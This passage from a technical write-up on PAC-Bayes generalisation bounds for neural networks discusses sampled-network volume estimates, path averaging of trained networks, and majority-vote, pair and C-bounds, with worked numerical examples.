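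In over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image data sets, their bound was non-vacuous and tracked the effects of the data set, the architecture and the number of training examples. They prove that it is within a constant factor of optimal for large training sets if the error falls as a power of the number of examples. They consider its rigour and the computation it needs promising but not settled. The bound applies to a network drawn at random from the restricted prior, not to one trained by SGD. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) cites evidence that SGD finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as these random draws, which makes the bound informative about trained networks but not a guarantee for them.

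For the same reason, the bound cannot reflect differences between optimisers. *Position* (2025) treats this as a strength, because measures based on weights can change with training details that hardly affect the test error. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) is more cautious. It notes that some PAC-Bayes bounds improve whenever the marginal likelihood rises, but finds only a limited connection between the marginal likelihood and the best bounds for deep networks.

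### Measuring the volume around a trained network

The formula −ln P(A) also applies to a smaller set A, such as the networks near one solution that behave almost identically. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates P(A) for such sets around trained networks. The basic method picks a random direction, finds the distance r at which the network's predictions change by a set amount, and averages rⁿ over many directions, where n is the number of weights.

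Because n is huge, a few very long directions dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size almost never includes them, so the estimate is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Using the running averages that the Adam optimiser already stores to sample flat directions more often gives larger and therefore more accurate estimates.

A network drawn from the initialisation of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of matching the model's predictions to within 0.01 nats. The negative log of this probability is 830 million nats, or 27 per weight. For the larger transformer with 12 blocks described earlier, the log of the number of permuted copies is about 264,000 nats, which is 0.03% of this figure. A bound would need 8.3 billion independent examples to reduce the contribution of the 830 million nats to 0.1.

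Requiring the predictions to stay almost the same is much stricter than requiring low training loss. The figure also depends on the cutoff. The log volume grew with the cutoff as if every weight mattered, so raising the cutoff tenfold would reduce the figure by about 36 million nats.

The method includes only networks connected to the trained one by a straight line that stays within the set, so it misses distant copies and regions that only a curved path can reach. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that the true volume may be infinite and that test loss can vary across a connected region, which makes a local measure more useful in practice.

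Local volume tracked generalisation in one controlled test. A ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights, trained to fit CIFAR-10 but to fail on a separate set of images, ended with a smaller volume than a normally trained one. Its volume was larger for much of training and became smaller at about 30,000 steps, when the loss on the validation images and the loss on the separate set diverged strongly.

### Averaging the functions along a path

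The networks along a path can make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions can give a lower error than any one of them. Benton and colleagues averaged three separately trained VGG-16s on CIFAR-10 and got an error of about 6.2%. Extending each network to a low-loss triangle and averaging 25 draws lowered this to about 5.7%. Each extra corner took 10 epochs of training, compared with 200 for a new network. Averaging permuted copies cannot help because they make identical predictions.

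The standard bound does not reflect this improvement because it concerns the average error of single draws, which is the same whether the draws fail on the same inputs or on different ones. For example, if three networks each misclassify 10% of the inputs, a random draw has an error of 10%. Their majority vote is always right if their errors don't overlap, but wrong 10% of the time if they all misclassify the same inputs.

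For squared loss, the loss of the averaged prediction equals the average loss minus the variance of the predictions. The Gaussian centred at (0, 0) in the two-neuron network is an extreme case, because its average output can be exactly right even though most draws are badly wrong.

Bounds for the majority vote use the fact that it can err only on inputs where at least half the draws err. Markov's inequality then limits the vote's error to twice the average error of a draw. This covers the vote but still ignores diversity. Applying the inequality to the squared share of wrong draws gives

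error of the vote ≤ 4 × probability that two independent draws are both wrong

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues published PAC-Bayes bounds of this form in 2020. We can compute one by treating a pair of networks as a single random object that makes an error when both networks do. The theorem then applies as before, except that the KL divergence doubles.

The next table gives new calculations that assume a KL divergence of 5 nats, 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a 10% training error for single draws.

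| How the draws err | Both wrong | Bound for one draw | Bound for the vote, from pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the same inputs | 10% | 10.7% | 43.4% |
| Independently, at the same rate on every input | 1% | 10.7% | 5.2% |

When the draws err on the same inputs, doubling the single-draw bound gives a better result, 21.4%. The pair bound improves on the single-draw bound only if two draws err together less than about a quarter as often as a single draw errs, and only if the KL divergence is small. For T-600, even if no two draws erred together, the doubled divergence would make the pair bound 68%, compared with 32% from doubling the single-draw bound.

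For two classes, the C-bound, which Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues introduced in 2006, is often tighter. If R is the average error of a draw, below ½, and D is how often two draws disagree, then

error of the vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R)² / (1 − 2D)

In the independent case, R is 0.1 and D is 0.18, so the formula gives zero when applied to the true rates. A guarantee from data would be higher, because it would need an upper bound on R and a lower bound on D, though D can be estimated without labels.

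Paths between real networks probably have too little diversity for the pair bound to help. The networks that Garipov and colleagues averaged on the ResNet-164 chain had test errors of roughly 25%, and the average of 50 of them had an error of 21.0%. If a majority vote did about as well, at least half the draws would be wrong on 21% of the images. With an average error of 25%, two draws would then both be wrong at least 7.9% of the time. The pair bound would be at least four times that, or 32%, which is above the error of a single network even before the KL divergence is added.
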